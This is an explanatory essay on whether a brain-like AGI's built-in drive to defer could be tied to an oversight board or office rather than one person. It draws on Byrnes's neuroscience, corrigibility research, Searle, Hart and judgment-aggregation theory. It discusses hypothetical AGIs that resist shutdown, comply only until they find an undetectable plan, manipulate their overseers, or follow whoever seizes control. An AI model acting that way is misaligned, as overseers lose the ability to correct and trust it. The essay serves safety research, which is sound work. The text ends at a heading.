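# Binding a brain-like AGI's deference to an office or committee instead of a person

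## How a brain-like AGI would come to defer to anyone

A brain-like AGI is a hypothetical artificial general intelligence that would run on the same kinds of learning and reward algorithms as the human brain. Its programmers would have to decide what it should want, and one option is a built-in drive to defer to an overseer. The overseer might be a particular person, an office (a position such as judge or chair that persists while its holders change), or a committee that continues after all its original members have left. Whether a built-in drive could attach to an office or committee, and stay attached as people come and go, depends on how the AGI would acquire motives.

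Steven Byrnes, a physicist who now works on AI safety, tries to answer that question in a series of posts called *Intro to Brain-Like-AGI Safety*. He first published the series in 2022 and revised much of it in January 2026. His account of the brain is contested, and most of its details have not yet been tested.

### Two subsystems

In *Two subsystems* (2026), Byrnes sorts the parts of the brain by whether they learn from scratch. Those that learn from scratch form the Learning Subsystem, which makes up more than 90 percent of the human brain and includes the cortex, hippocampus, striatum, amygdala and cerebellum. On this view, their outputs at birth are noise, like those of an artificial neural network with random starting weights, and become useful to the animal only with experience. The genome supplies things such as the learning rules, the large-scale wiring and the speed of learning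 in each region, but no content. Everything a person knows about kitchens, debt or parliament accumulates during that person's life in a world-model, a vast store of concepts and predictions.

The remaining tenth or less, mainly the hypothalamus and brainstem, is the Steering Subsystem. Its rules come from the genome and change little. One rule raises goosebumps when the body is cold. Another produces hunger when the body is short of food and starts rewarding the cortex for finding some. Byrnes compares such rules to the lines of tax software that attach a particular form to every return from Texas.

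The Steering Subsystem also trains the rest of the brain, mostly by sending it rewards. Byrnes argues that squirrels and people have roughly similar learning algorithms in the cortex, but that a squirrel's brainstem rewards burying nuts and a human's rewards high social status (he admits that this oversimplifies). He calls the components of the reward function innate drives, and hunger comes from one of them. Wanting to get out of debt is instead an explicit goal, which emerges when innate drives act on a mind that has learned what debt is.

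An AGI built along these lines would have a learning algorithm in place of the cortex and ordinary human-written code in place of the hypothalamus. In *New version of "Intro to Brain-Like-AGI Safety"*, Byrnes describes its reward function as a slot in the source code where programmers can put whatever they want. He adds that no one knows what code would make the AGI care whether people live or die.

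### One cycle of thought

When a person at a desk thinks "I'm going to eat that candy now", the thought is a pattern of activity across the cortex that draws on what they have learned about candy, wrappers and desks. Innate circuitry in the hypothalamus cannot use this pattern until something translates it.

Byrnes assigns the translation to what he calls Thought Assessors. Each is a learned predictor that forecasts one Steering Subsystem signal, such as a sweet taste, goosebumps or tears, shortly before it arrives. He guesses that a brain has hundreds or thousands of them. The list of signals is innate and includes goosebumps but not, for example, debt. Each predictor learns from experience which thoughts tend to precede its signal.

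For the candy thought, the sweetness forecast is high. Together, the forecasts form a scorecard with the same rows in every human brain, so innate circuitry can use it. The Steering Subsystem combines the scorecard with information it receives directly, such as pain and hunger, and computes a valence, an overall rating of how good or bad the thought is. A thought with strongly positive valence persists and takes control of the muscles, while one with strongly negative valence vanishes and the cortex produces another.

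If the candy turns out to be salted liquorice, no sweetness arrives, and the sweetness predictor adjusts its connections to give thoughts of this kind a lower score next time. Byrnes calls this correcting signal a ground-truth signal.

One of the Thought Assessors forecasts valence, and the Steering Subsystem can either adopt that forecast or override it. For example, an animal that has learned to dread an intensely salty taste will seek it out when its body runs short of salt. The learned forecast is still "bad", but another predictor predicts salt, and an innate rule makes salt good when the animal lacks it.

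Reward in this model therefore depends on what the animal is thinking as well as on what happens to it, so a plan can attract or repel the animal before it acts. If a programmer could write a suitable drive, it would influence an AGI's intention to disobey before the AGI acted on it.

### The grounding problem

Sweetness is an easy case because the tongue supplies the correction. For most of what people care about, there is no sense organ to do this. An essay on Byrnes's theory by another researcher, in the magazine Asterisk, gives the example of blundering in front of a scientist one admires. Some innate circuit presumably helps to produce the shame that follows, but no innate circuit contains a description of a scientist, and the genome cannot specify in advance which neurons will come to represent one.

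The cognitive scientist Stevan Harnad coined the term "symbol grounding problem" for the question of how symbols connect to the things they stand for. *Symbol grounding & human social instincts* (Byrnes, 2025) uses the term for the question of how learned concepts connect to innate reactions. Byrnes argues that the genome cannot wire the right neurons to the right drive, because the concepts form during life, in places the genome cannot anticipate. He adds that a learning algorithm would need a ground-truth signal to find the connection, so an explanation based on learning is incomplete until it specifies how the brain computes that signal.

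A programmer faces the same difficulty because she writes the reward function before training starts, when the AGI's world-model is empty. Later the world-model will hold an enormous number of unlabelled concepts. According to Byrnes's *"Learning from scratch" in the brain* (2026), the concept she needs is at best buried somewhere among them, and early in training it may not exist. She therefore cannot write "reward the AGI for respecting the board", just as the genome cannot encode "feel shame before scientists".

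People do feel shame and loyalty, so Byrnes infers that evolution solved the problem somehow, and he has proposed circuits that might be the solution. He concedes that a reader could instead conclude that the problem has no solution and that his model of the brain is wrong.

### Does the cortex start empty?

Byrnes expects the evolutionary psychologists Leda Cosmides, John Tooby and Steven Pinker to reject the premise. They work in a tradition that holds that the mind has specialised innate modules. Other opponents speak of "evolutionary pretraining", the idea that a newborn's cortex resembles a neural network that has already been through a round of training and can perform useful behaviours from the start. Clever behaviour in the first hours of life would support either position, since a baby has had little time to learn anything.

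Byrnes replies that the brainstem can account for what newborns do. He cites a 1991 paper in which Morton and Johnson attribute newborn perception and movement mainly to regions below the cortex, and a 2023 paper in which Blumberg and Adolph argue that cortical control of the eyes, head and limbs is absent at birth and emerges slowly over the first year and beyond. He also distrusts some of the reported skills. Researchers have argued for decades over whether newborns imitate an adult who sticks out his tongue, and newborns also stick out their tongues in response to flashing lights and bursts of music. And by three months, an infant has had about four million waking seconds to learn.

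He also argues from the brain's wiring. The human cerebellum contains about 50 billion granule cells, tiny neurons that mix incoming signals, and a genome of less than a gigabyte could hardly specify every connection among them. If the fine wiring is random, the circuits that receive its output must learn to use it.

None of this settles whether the theory is correct. Byrnes says his confidence comes mostly from the number of facts he has explained by assuming that the cortex learns from scratch, but a theory's author is badly placed to weigh that kind of evidence. The Asterisk essay is sympathetic to the theory but calls it "far from validated in its details". It cites a 2023 paper in *Nature* by Fei Chen and colleagues, who found a disproportionate share of the mouse brain's cell types in the hypothalamus, midbrain and brainstem. That finding fits the idea of an elaborate innate steering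 system, but it doesn't test whether Thought Assessors exist.

The dispute over whether the cortex has innate modules matters less for an office than for a face. Any such modules would presumably cover things that mattered to human ancestors, such as faces, kin and perhaps rank. An AI company's oversight board is a recent invention, so an AGI with human-like modules would still have to learn what one was.

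The whole subject also depends on how AGI is built. Byrnes thinks today's large language models fall short of AGI. He expects superintelligent brain-like AGI in 5 to 25 years, though he says it might come sooner or later. Many AI researchers think language models can reach AGI without a brain-like design, and the Asterisk essay grants that if they are right, Byrnes's model has little bearing on AI safety.

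### What a deference drive would be

Byrnes sorts the possible contents of a Steering Subsystem into three groups. The first contains drives that may be necessary for any kind of intelligence, such as curiosity. The second contains drives that humans have but intelligence does not require, such as those behind sympathy and disgust. The third contains anything else a programmer might think of, such as a drive to increase a company's bank balance. Byrnes includes a drive to do whatever a human supervisor wants in this third group, and says that no one knows how to implement it.

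A deference drive, which is closely related to that last entry, is an innate drive that would make an AGI want to accept instruction and correction from its overseer. Potham and Harms (2025), in *Corrigibility as a Singular Target*, describe what such acceptance would involve. They write about foundation models, the large general-purpose models in use today, and propose several ways to train the disposition in, including fine-tuning on examples of it and reinforcement learning with a mathematically specified reward for it. The behaviour they describe also applies to a brain-like AGI. The system accepts shutdown, modification and changes of goal without resisting, deceiving or manipulating its overseer, whom they call the principal. It volunteers information about its own flaws and asks before doing anything irreversible.

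Obeying a command is narrower than deferring to its source. An AGI ordered to run a power station might do so faithfully but resist when the operators try to switch it off, because it can't run the station while it is off. Potham and Harms propose testing for the difference by giving a system detailed instructions, later giving it new ones that conflict with them, and seeing which it follows. A deferential system follows the new ones because it is attached to the source of the instructions, and that attachment extends to instructions not yet given.

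Fear of punishment can look like deference from outside. An AGI that complies because it expects to be caught disobeying loses that reason once it finds a plan nobody will detect, and a capable one may wait for such a plan. Under a deference drive, the reward would depend on the thought of deferring. The thought "I'll hand this decision back" would have positive valence, and "I'll hide this from them" would have negative valence, even when nobody was monitoring the AGI. Whether training would produce that motive or only the fearful one is a separate question, since both lead to the same behavior while somebody is watching.

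Even an AGI that sincerely wanted only to do what its overseer wished could make its work easier by changing those wishes. In *Empowerment, corrigibility, etc. are simple abstractions (of a messed-up ontology)*, Byrnes points out that human goals can be manipulated, and that nobody has found a principled line between advising people and brainwashing them.

The drive also puts a great deal of responsibility on the overseer. Potham and Harms include short stories meant to teach a model the behavior they want. In one, the principal orders a pamphlet denying the Holocaust, and the agent refuses and offers accurate history instead. They mark the refusal as a failure because the agent is pursuing something other than the principal's power to direct it. Elsewhere they call for certified principals, audits and technical limits on certain harmful acts, whatever the principal commands. Those safeguards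 would be separate from the drive, so what the drive itself leads the agent to do still depends entirely on who counts as the overseer.

### Alice, Ben and the board

Suppose an AI company sets up a seven-member oversight board. The charter that creates the board sets out who may sit on it and authorizes a majority to instruct, correct or shut down the company's brain-like AGI. Alice chairs the board and announces its decisions, so for three years the AGI hears nearly every instruction in her voice. Then her term ends and Ben succeeds her.

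The designers want the AGI to accept the board's next decision from Ben as readily as it would have from Alice. If Alice telephones a week later with an order, they want the AGI to treat her like any other caller. They would also want it to have balked at any order she gave while she was still chair that the board had not adopted.

The AGI's designers could have settled for a drive to defer to one person, Alice. Potham and Harms write about designated human principals and leave oversight by teams to later research, so the case for an office has to start from the ordinary facts that people die and give way under threat. An AGI that deferred to Alice alone would have nobody to correct it after her death, and it might go on acting on its own guess at what she would have wanted. Anyone who could coerce Alice would also control everything she controls, whereas to control a seven-member board that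 decides by majority, an attacker would have to coerce four members without alerting the other three.

Even without an outside attacker, a sole overseer could abuse the AGI by secretly giving it orders that serve their own ends, and a purely deferential AGI would carry them out. An office can come with limited powers, a record of its decisions and a procedure for removing its holder, but these restrain the holder only if the AGI's deference depends on them. Even if Alice never abuses her position, she will eventually retire. If the AGI's drive to defer is directed at her rather than her office, she will still control the AGI after Ben succeeds her.

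Deferring to an office has its own risks. Someone who could never have corrupted Alice might fill the board with allies while following every formal rule, and an AGI that deferred to the board would then serve them. A board can also deadlock, or take a week over a decision that needs an hour. A trustworthy individual avoids both problems for as long as she lives and stays trustworthy, so the case for an office is stronger the longer the AGI will run.

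The first problem with choosing the office arises when the AGI has to think about the board. Suppose the board votes for a shutdown, and the AGI thinks "I'll finish this experiment first". A well-trained deference predictor would give that thought a low score, leading to negative valence, and another thought would replace it, perhaps "I'll stop now". But the predictor could have learned this only from corrections, so code in the Steering Subsystem must earlier have detected when the AGI was deferring to the board and sent a ground-truth signal at those moments.

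Studies of newborns suggest that the human brainstem directs attention to faces before the cortex has learned what a face is, and Byrnes suspects that an AGI would need something similar for people and their speech. To bind deference to a person, programmers could start with a crude detector for a face or a voice, possibly even Alice's, and derive corrections from it. An office has no face or voice. The AGI encounters the board only through its documents and its members, and for three years it has dealt mostly with Alice. A detector that works on sight or sound will respond to her, but it will respond to Ben only as another person talking.

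## What separates an office or a committee from the people in it

When Ben succeeds Alice, only their positions change. To follow the change, the AGI would have to distinguish several things that it encountered together while Alice was chair.

| Term | Meaning | What makes it the same one later |
|---|---|---|
| Person | A human being, such as Alice | One continuous life; in practice a face or voice usually settles the matter |
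| Holder | The person who occupies an office at a given time | The same person still has the office; Alice outlives her time as holder |
| Office | A position with powers and duties, such as the chair | The rule behind the position still holds, and each holder gained the position under it |
| Committee | A set of seats with a procedure for making joint decisions, such as the board | The seats and the procedure continue, whoever sits |
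| Institution | A lasting system of rules and positions, such as the company or a court | People go on treating its rules as binding |
| Constitution | The rules that create an institution's offices and committees; the board's charter is a small one | Changes come through its own amendment procedure, and people still accept the result |

A camera could follow Alice from one year to the next but not the office of chair, because an office depends on a rule that lasts only while people keep accepting it. The philosophers John Searle and H. L. A. Hart each tried to explain what that acceptance consists of. Both wrote about human societies, so applying their accounts to an AGI is an extrapolation.

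### What makes Ben the chair

A pocket knife cuts because of its shape and hardness, but a twenty-euro note can buy lunch only because people accept it as money. In *Human Social Reality and Language*, Searle calls this a "status function", meaning a function that a person or object can perform only because people collectively accept that it has a certain status. His examples include the president of the United States and his own professorship.

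He writes the usual rule behind a status function as "X counts as Y in context C". Smit and Buekens (2023) illustrate the formula with Joe Biden, who counted as president when they wrote. At the company, Ben is X, the chair is Y, and C is the company under its charter once Alice's term has ended.

These rules build on one another. Searle points out that certain noises count as an English sentence, that uttering certain sentences counts as making a promise, and that some promises count as a legal contract. In the boardroom, a raised hand counts as a vote, four votes out of seven count as a majority, a majority at a proper meeting counts as a decision of the board, and the decision counts as an instruction to the AGI. An AGI watching through a camera would see only the hands. The rules also depend on other institutions. There is no chair without a board, a company and company law, so the AGI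 could hardly learn what a chair is without learning a good deal about the rest.

A status comes with rights and duties, and Searle argues that these give people reasons to act that don't depend on what they want. A manager who dislikes Ben still has a reason to carry out the board's decision when Ben announces it.

Searle's formula has exceptions, and two matter for the board. The first is that people sometimes confer a status without any rule. Colleagues may put off every decision until Sally arrives, treating her as the boss although nobody appointed her. If the company's staff went on consulting Alice after she retired, she would acquire this kind of informal status. An AGI that looked only for the person everyone treats as in charge might then pick Alice over Ben.

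Sometimes there is also no X, meaning no person or object that counts as the institution. The founders of a corporation declare that it now exists, without declaring any building or group of people to be the corporation. Searle describes the result as an abstract entity with no physical reality. His earlier work had required some physical thing beneath every status function, even if it was only a blip on a computer disk. The philosopher Barry Smith objected, in an exchange with Searle called *The Construction of Social Reality*, that nobody can buy anything with a blip. In his view, the blip represents the money, and Searle had confused a record with the thing recorded. In the later *Human Social Reality and Language*, Searle too describes a bank balance as a representation of money that has no physical existence.

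Smith's distinction applies to the board. Its minutes, membership list and page on the company website are records of it, and a clerk can get them wrong or a forger can alter them. An AGI that treated the membership list as the board itself would defer to anyone who could edit the list.

In *Social Ontology* (2006), Searle insists that institutional facts are objective even though they exist only because people collectively accept them. An AGI that believed Alice was still chair would therefore be mistaken, but inspecting Alice or Ben could not reveal the mistake, because it concerns what people collectively accept. The office has no physical mark of its own, since a badge or seal identifies the holder only because people accept it as a sign of the office.

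### Obeying Alice and accepting a rule

Searle's account leaves open whose acceptance matters and what they accept. Hart, a legal philosopher, took up both questions in *The Concept of Law* (1961). He argued against the theory, which he associated with John Austin, that law consists of the orders of a sovereign whom most people habitually obey and who habitually obeys nobody.

In the chapter *Sovereign and Subject*, Hart imagines a king, Rex, who reigns for so long that his people obey him out of habit. Rex dies, and his son Rex II gives his first order. The people's habit of obeying Rex doesn't give his son a right to rule or make it likely that anyone will obey him. If law depended on habitual obedience, no one could make law until a new habit had formed. Real legal systems avoid this gap with a rule that settles the succession in advance. If people already accept, while Rex is alive, that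 they should obey the eldest living descendant in a certain line, then Rex is just the person who currently qualifies. His son's first order is law at once, even if the son dies before anyone forms a habit of obeying him.

A habit requires only that people act alike, as when most of a town goes to the cinema on Saturday nights. When a group has a rule, people also criticise those who break it and think the criticism justified, and at least some of them treat the rule as a standard for everyone. Hart calls this attitude the internal aspect of rules. Chess players, for example, all move the queen in the same way and also have views about how anyone ought to move it.

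The AGI's record of doing what Alice announced fits the rule "obey Alice" as well as it fits "obey the board, for which the chair speaks". The two rules call for different actions once Ben takes over as chair, or earlier if Alice gives an order that the board never adopted.

An accepted rule covers past holders of an office as well as future ones. In 1944 an English court convicted a woman of telling fortunes, under the Witchcraft Act of 1735. The courts accepted a rule that Parliament's enactments stayed law until a later Parliament repealed them, even though nobody in 1944 was in the habit of obeying George II and his Parliament. Similarly, a limit that the board placed on the AGI under Alice would remain in force under Ben until the board lifted it.

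Hart traces such rules back to their source in another chapter, *The Foundations of a Legal System*. A by-law of Oxfordshire County Council is valid if the council made it under powers given by a minister's order. The order is valid if a statute gave the minister power to make it, and the statute is valid because the Queen in Parliament enacted it. Questions about validity stop there, at what Hart calls the rule of recognition, which officials use to identify everything else that counts as law.

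The rule of recognition is itself neither valid nor invalid. Hart compares it to the standard metre bar in Paris, which people used to test other measures of a metre but could not sensibly test against itself. The rule exists only as a practice among courts, officials and private persons, who use it to identify the law.

The board's charter is one link in a chain of authority. Ben's instruction counts if the board decided on it, the decision counts if it complied with the charter, and the charter counts if company law allows it. Company law depends on the courts' practice. An AGI could check each link against the one above it until it reached the last, where it would have to look at what people do.

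The AGI would not have to look at everyone. Hart holds that ordinary citizens can keep a legal system going merely by obeying, from any motive, and that many of them know little about where the law comes from. Officials, however, must treat the rule of recognition as a shared standard and criticise one another for departing from it. Most people will never have heard of the company's board, so the AGI would learn very little about it from a survey of public opinion. It would learn far more from the board's members, the company's lawyers, the courts and the engineers who control the off switch.

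Knowing what these people accept is different from accepting it. An outsider can correctly report that the English recognise whatever the Queen in Parliament enacts as law, yet feel no obligation to comply. According to Hart, a judge who declares a statute valid is applying the rule rather than predicting what other officials will do. A brain-like AGI might have a perfect outsider's description of the board in its world-model but no inclination to defer to the board. That inclination would have to come from the deference drive.

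An AGI that follows whoever is likely to get their way would change sides during a successful coup, and it would have no reason to defer to a legitimate board that was about to lose. Programmers might still be tempted to build one, because this rule would be easier to learn. The AGI could correct its predictions by checking them against what happened.

### Why a committee is harder

Only one person holds the chair at a time, so if Ben's announcement is unclear, the AGI can ask him what he meant. The board has seven members, who may disagree about what it has decided and why.

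List's *Three kinds of collective attitudes* distinguishes three things people may mean when they say that a group believes or wants something. An aggregate attitude summarizes what the members think, as an opinion poll does. A common attitude is held by every member and is a matter of common awareness among them. A corporate attitude belongs to the group as an agent in its own right. Some philosophers doubt that corporate attitudes exist. Anthony Quinton wrote in 1975 that talk of a group's beliefs is plainly a metaphor, an indirect way of talking about its members. But List and Pettit (2011) argue in *Group agency* that there really are group agents over and above the individuals who compose them.

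Part of their case comes from a puzzle about voting. Suppose the board lets a committee of three of its members, Ben, Carla and Dev, decide on shutdowns. Under the charter, the committee must order a shutdown if and only if the AGI has a serious fault and the engineers cannot repair it while the AGI is running.

| | Serious fault? | Repair needs a shutdown? | Shut down? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ben | Yes | No | No |
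| Carla | No | Yes | No |
| Dev | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Majority | Yes | Yes | No |

Each member's conclusion follows from their own premises, but the group accepts both premises and rejects the conclusion that follows from them. Ben and Dev form the majority on the fault, and Carla and Dev form the majority on the repair, so only Dev accepts both premises.

Legal scholars first noticed the pattern in courts with several judges. In an example from Kornhauser and Sager, a defendant is liable only if there was a valid contract and he breached it. The three judges divide the same way Ben, Carla and Dev do. List and Pettit (2002), in *Aggregating sets of judgments*, call this the discursive dilemma because it can arise in any group that reasons from premises to a conclusion.

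If the committee votes only on the last column, the AGI keeps running. If it votes on the premises and lets the conclusion follow, the AGI shuts down. The members and their opinions are the same in both cases, so the difference comes from the procedure. List and Pettit also describe three workers who must decide whether to give up a pay rise to fund a safety device. They agree to make the sacrifice if the danger is serious, the device is effective and the loss is bearable. Each worker rejects a different premise, so each premise has majority support but all three workers oppose the sacrifice. If the group voted on the premises, it would adopt a measure that none of its members supports.

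Neither voting on the conclusion nor voting on the premises is always more cautious. Philip Pettit's *Groups with Minds of Their Own* (2003) discusses a case in which an appellant should get a retrial if either of two errors occurred at the first trial. One judge finds the first error, another finds the second and the last finds neither. If the judges vote on the conclusion, they grant the retrial by two to one. If they vote on each premise, they deny it, because only one judge finds each error. So if the charter required a shutdown when either of two faults was present, a committee could order a shutdown by voting on the conclusion but not by voting on the premises. If the charter required both faults, the reverse could happen.

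It is natural to hope for a better voting rule. List and Pettit prove that none exists if the rule has to meet three conditions:

- Universal domain: the procedure works for every possible combination of rational individual judgments.
- Anonymity: the result stays the same if members swap their sets of judgments.
- Systematicity: the group's answer to each question depends only on the members' answers to that question, and in the same way for every question.

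A set of judgments is rational in their sense if it is complete, consistent and deductively closed. A complete set includes each proposition on the agenda or its negation, and a consistent set never includes both. A deductively closed set includes every proposition on the agenda that follows from those already in the set. The theorem is that no procedure meeting the three conditions always gives the group a rational set of judgments when the agenda includes two separate propositions, their conjunction and the negation of that conjunction.

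For three members, the committee's votes are enough to prove it. Anonymity and systematicity together imply that only the number of supporters can matter. Suppose two members believe there is a serious fault, two believe that repair needs a shutdown, and two deny that both claims are true. If two supporters are enough, the committee contradicts itself by accepting each claim and denying that both are true. If two are not enough, the committee does not accept the denial, so by completeness it must accept that both claims are true. By deductive closure it must then accept that there is a serious fault, even though that claim has only two supporters.

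Requiring a two-thirds majority or unanimity doesn't help, because those rules meet the same three conditions. Under unanimity, the committee would have no view on any of its questions.

Real committees can function by giving up some of their disagreement, since members can talk until their views converge. List and Pettit cite a result that majority voting gives a rational outcome when an odd number of members can be ordered from left to right so that, on every question, everyone who says yes is on one side of everyone who says no. The group then adopts the views of the middle member. But discussion may not produce such an order, and choosing members who already think alike would reduce the range of judgment on the board.

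A group can instead give one person the authority to settle its judgments, perhaps only when a conflict arises. That would make the board coherent, but Alice or Ben would then make its hardest decisions, and the point of deferring to a board was to avoid depending on one person.

The remaining practical route is to give some questions priority, usually the premises, and derive the answers to the rest from them. This requires the members to agree on which questions come first, and they may not. It also tempts them to vote tactically. Ben opposes a shutdown, and under premise voting he can prevent one by claiming to see no serious fault. List notes that people may misstate their attitudes when they stand to gain from it, so even an accurate count of the votes might not show what the members think.

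A deference drive might lead an AGI to try to please its overseer by working out what the overseer would want. If the overseer is Alice, there is usually a fact about what she would want, even if the AGI gets it wrong. List argues that a group such as a board has no aggregate attitude independent of the rule for combining its members' attitudes. He cites the political scientist William Riker, who held that there is no "will of the people" apart from the voting procedure that generates it. The AGI could know the opinions of Ben, Carla and Dev perfectly and still be unable to say whether the committee wants a shutdown until the charter specifies how to combine their votes.

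The same problem can develop over months. List and Pettit describe a political party that votes in January to cut taxes, votes in June to spend more on defence, and must decide in September whether to cut spending elsewhere. The earlier votes affect the September decision, but a different group of members may have formed the majority each time. An AGI that read the board's past decisions as one person's wishes could find that they contradict each other, even though no member had changed their mind.

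### Five awkward cases

Suppose Alice's term as chair ends on a Friday and the board won't choose Ben until the following month. The office still exists because the charter provides for it, but nobody holds it. A person can't fall vacant the way an office can, so an AGI that identified the chair with Alice would have trouble with a vacancy. The AGI shouldn't keep treating her as chair or conclude that nobody oversees it. The other six members can still decide by majority, but they might split three to three, so the charter would need a way to break ties.

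Suppose Ben and Carla both claim to have won the election for chair. If they disagree only about whether a late ballot counts, they both still accept the charter, which may well contain the answer, and a court could supply one if it doesn't. The situation is worse if half the company follows Ben under the old charter and half follows Carla under a new one, because the shared acceptance that created the office has broken down. Hart observes that after a revolution or an occupation, there may be no exact moment when the old system ends. Similarly, there may be no fact for a while about who is chair, and an AGI that always named someone would then be wrong.

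A meeting without a quorum looks much more orderly. The charter requires five members to be present, but three turn up and vote unanimously to give the AGI new powers. In Hart's account of limits on a legislature, if Rex tries to make a law outside his constitutional powers, he has disobeyed nobody, but he has failed to make a law. The three members have likewise failed to make a decision, so an AGI that ignores their vote does not disobey the board. The AGI may learn of the missing members only after it has acted, and a later meeting may ratify the vote as of the original date, much as the restored governments Hart mentions pass retrospective laws. The AGI would then have to remember both that the vote had no force when it was cast and that the board has since decided to treat it as if it had.

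Alice may also speak for herself while she is still chair. She might phone the AGI and ask it to stop an experiment because the noise is bothering her. Rex's people similarly need to distinguish his laws from his private orders to his wife, and Hart suggests that they might adopt rules about a special style for official acts. The board could require numbered written decisions. The AGI could then treat Alice's call as a colleague's request, which it might grant or refuse. Medieval lawyers drew a related distinction between the king and the crown. A separate problem arises when a holder uses the proper form to exceed her powers.

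Finally, the board may rewrite its own charter. Suppose an amendment needs five votes out of seven, and five members vote to give the chair sole authority to instruct the AGI. The board has followed its own procedure, so it is still the same board, although it has given away the power that made it worth deferring to. If only four members vote for the change, the amendment is void under the old charter, but the staff might follow the new rules anyway, for years, without objection. The courts might still enforce the old charter. If they too came to accept the new one, Hart's account gives no reason to say that the old rules still governed the company.

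To handle all of these cases, an AGI's concept of the board would have to represent at least the following:

- the seats separately from the people in them, with the dates on which each person took and left a seat, and the possibility that a seat is empty
- the rules by which someone gains or loses a seat, so that it can assess a new member's claim before that member has given any orders
- the capacity in which a member is speaking, and the form that an official decision must take
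- the quorum, the voting rule and the order of the questions, with "no decision" as a possible outcome
- earlier decisions that remain in force, and what to do when they conflict
- the difference between the board and its records, which may be wrong or forged
- the version of the charter that applied on a given date, and whether later changes followed the amendment procedure
- the people whose acceptance keeps the charter in force, and how sure the AGI can be that they still accept it

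## Whether an innate drive can reach an abstract concept

Even if an AGI could represent everything on that list, its designers would still have to connect the deference drive to its concept of the board. The grounding problem suggests a simple argument that nobody could make the connection:

1. An innate drive responds only to signals that the Steering Subsystem can use.
2. When such signals concern other people, they come from simple innate detectors of things like faces, voices and touch.
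3. An office has no face, voice or skin, so it sets off none of these detectors.
4. Therefore nobody can aim an innate drive at an office.

Byrnes accepts the claim about usable signals. In *Neuroscience of human social instincts* (first published in 2024, revised in 2026), he imagines taking the point of view of a woman called Zoe who is looking at a saxophone. The Steering Subsystem can't use this thought because it has no information about saxophones, though it can respond to physiological arousal (bodily alertness).

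It also seems right that an office sets off no detectors, so the argument depends on whether detectors are the only source of signals about people. Byrnes thinks they are not, and his theory of human social instincts explains why.

### How a social reflex can fire in an empty room

The first of the theory's four ingredients is a set of detectors like those in the argument. The brainstem runs crude, fixed checks on incoming sights, sounds and touches. One responds to a scuttling spider, but it matches little more than blobs and patterns of motion, so it also responds to centipedes and misses a venomous spider that looks odd and sits still. Byrnes is confident that nearly every animal has similar detectors for its own species, since nearly every animal treats its own kind differently when it mates, fights or raises young. He thinks that in people, a face, a gait, a voice or a touch triggers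 a brief, involuntary shift of attention. He called this the "thinking of a conspecific" (a member of the same species) flag until April 2026, when he renamed it the social attention reflex.

The mechanism also needs a Thought Assessor, which Byrnes here calls a short-term predictor. Suppose programmers gave the AGI the same reflex, and Alice speaks to it. Her voice sets off a detector, which triggers the reflex, and the reflex serves as a ground-truth signal. The predictor then strengthens the link between the reflex and whatever the AGI is thinking about, which might include Alice, her name and the meeting she is chairing.

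Weeks later, the AGI receives a memo from Alice. Nobody is in the room and no detector responds, but the memo makes the AGI think of Alice, and the predictor forecasts the reflex. The Steering Subsystem can then trigger the reflex based on that forecast, which Byrnes calls defer-to-predictor mode. The same mechanism would explain why people get nervous when somebody tells them there is a spider behind them.

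Byrnes considers the theory up to this point "rock-solid". He feels "pretty good" about the two remaining ingredients, which concern the other person's feelings.

To recognise a feeling in Zoe, a brain first has to find the same feeling among its own unlabelled concepts. Byrnes proposes a predictor that takes the cortex's model of the body's internal state as input and learns which patterns there go with, say, real physiological arousal. The Steering Subsystem lets the predictor learn only while the person is attending to their own body. At other times the predictor still produces an output, but its connections don't change. Without this restriction, it would start to unlearn the connection between the concept of rage and actual rage whenever someone read about a furious hero while their own body was fairly calm. Byrnes compares this to a linear probe, a simple classifier that researchers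 train to find a concept inside an artificial neural network.

The last ingredient applies the predictor to another person. When Zoe walks in, the social attention reflex cuts off attention to the observer's own body for a fraction of a second. The parts of the cortex that model feelings then represent whatever feeling best fits the rest of the thought, which is about Zoe, so if she looks stressed, they represent stress. The predictor responds as it would to the observer's own stress, and a gate that opens only during the reflex passes its output on as information about Zoe. The Steering Subsystem thus gets a usable signal about another person's feelings, without any information about who Zoe is.

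One reader objected that thinking "she's happy" is too unlike being happy for this to work. Byrnes replied that "I am juggling" and "you are juggling" are also different thoughts, but they share a concept, which is why the same word fits both. His reply explains how a signal could carry over from thoughts about oneself to thoughts about someone else, but it doesn't show that brains work this way. He has only guesses about where in the brain the reflex is, and suggests that experimenters could look for it by finding the brainstem's face detector and tracing its outputs.

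According to *Neuroscience of human social instincts*, the only input that reaches the innate drive is a learned association between the person in mind and the concept of a feeling, so the drive can respond to the thought that Zoe is stressed even if she isn't. By the same reasoning, a board would not need to have feelings. The AGI's world-model would only need to link the thought of the board with the concept of displeasure, much as a lawyer's does when she reads that the court disapproves of her conduct.

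Byrnes holds that social instincts can respond directly only to what somebody seems to feel, not to what they think or see. This implies that the Steering Subsystem could not respond directly to the content of a board's decision. Such a drive could reward the thought "the board would be pleased", but "the board has resolved to end the experiment" would affect it only through a connection with somebody's pleasure or displeasure.

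### Sympathy Reward and Approval Reward

Byrnes builds two rewards from these ingredients. Each depends on how the other person seems to feel, on whether the observer regards that person as a friend or an enemy, and on how much seems to be at stake in dealing with them. A rough formula would be:

reward ≈ attitude × stakes × apparent feeling

Attitude is positive for a friend and negative for an enemy, and apparent feeling is positive for pleasure and negative for displeasure. A friend's pleasure is therefore rewarding and a friend's pain is unpleasant. For an enemy the signs reverse, which produces spite. Byrnes would consider fixing an AGI's attitude at "friend", but he worries that leaving out a major human emotion could interfere with the AGI's ability to recognize it in people.

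*Notes on technical alignment via human-like social drives* (2026) calls the reward a person gets from a friend's pleasure Sympathy Reward. The same circuit produces Approval Reward when the friend is thinking about that person. Such moments are common because the social attention reflex often fires when somebody looks the person in the eye or says "hey", and somebody who does that is usually thinking about them. With enough of these moments, the person comes to want others to think well of them. By generalization, they also start to enjoy imagining that approval, and this develops into pride and a self-image.

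Approval Reward is more useful than Sympathy Reward to a designer who wants deference. An AGI with only Sympathy Reward would want people to feel pleasure, and Byrnes fears that a powerful one might strap everyone to tables on heroin drips. He thinks Approval Reward pushes an AGI towards respecting people's preferences and taking pride in following their norms.

Neither reward was designed to take votes into account. Byrnes suspects that people react more strongly to someone tall, because a tall person could beat them up, and to anyone with the power to change their lives. If an AGI's sense of what is at stake worked similarly, the approval of one imposing board member could outweigh that of two quiet ones, even though the charter gives each member one vote.

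Byrnes calls these particular circuits speculative and "oversimplified at best". As far as he knows, nobody has found the neurons that would represent friend and enemy.

### Three routes from people to a board

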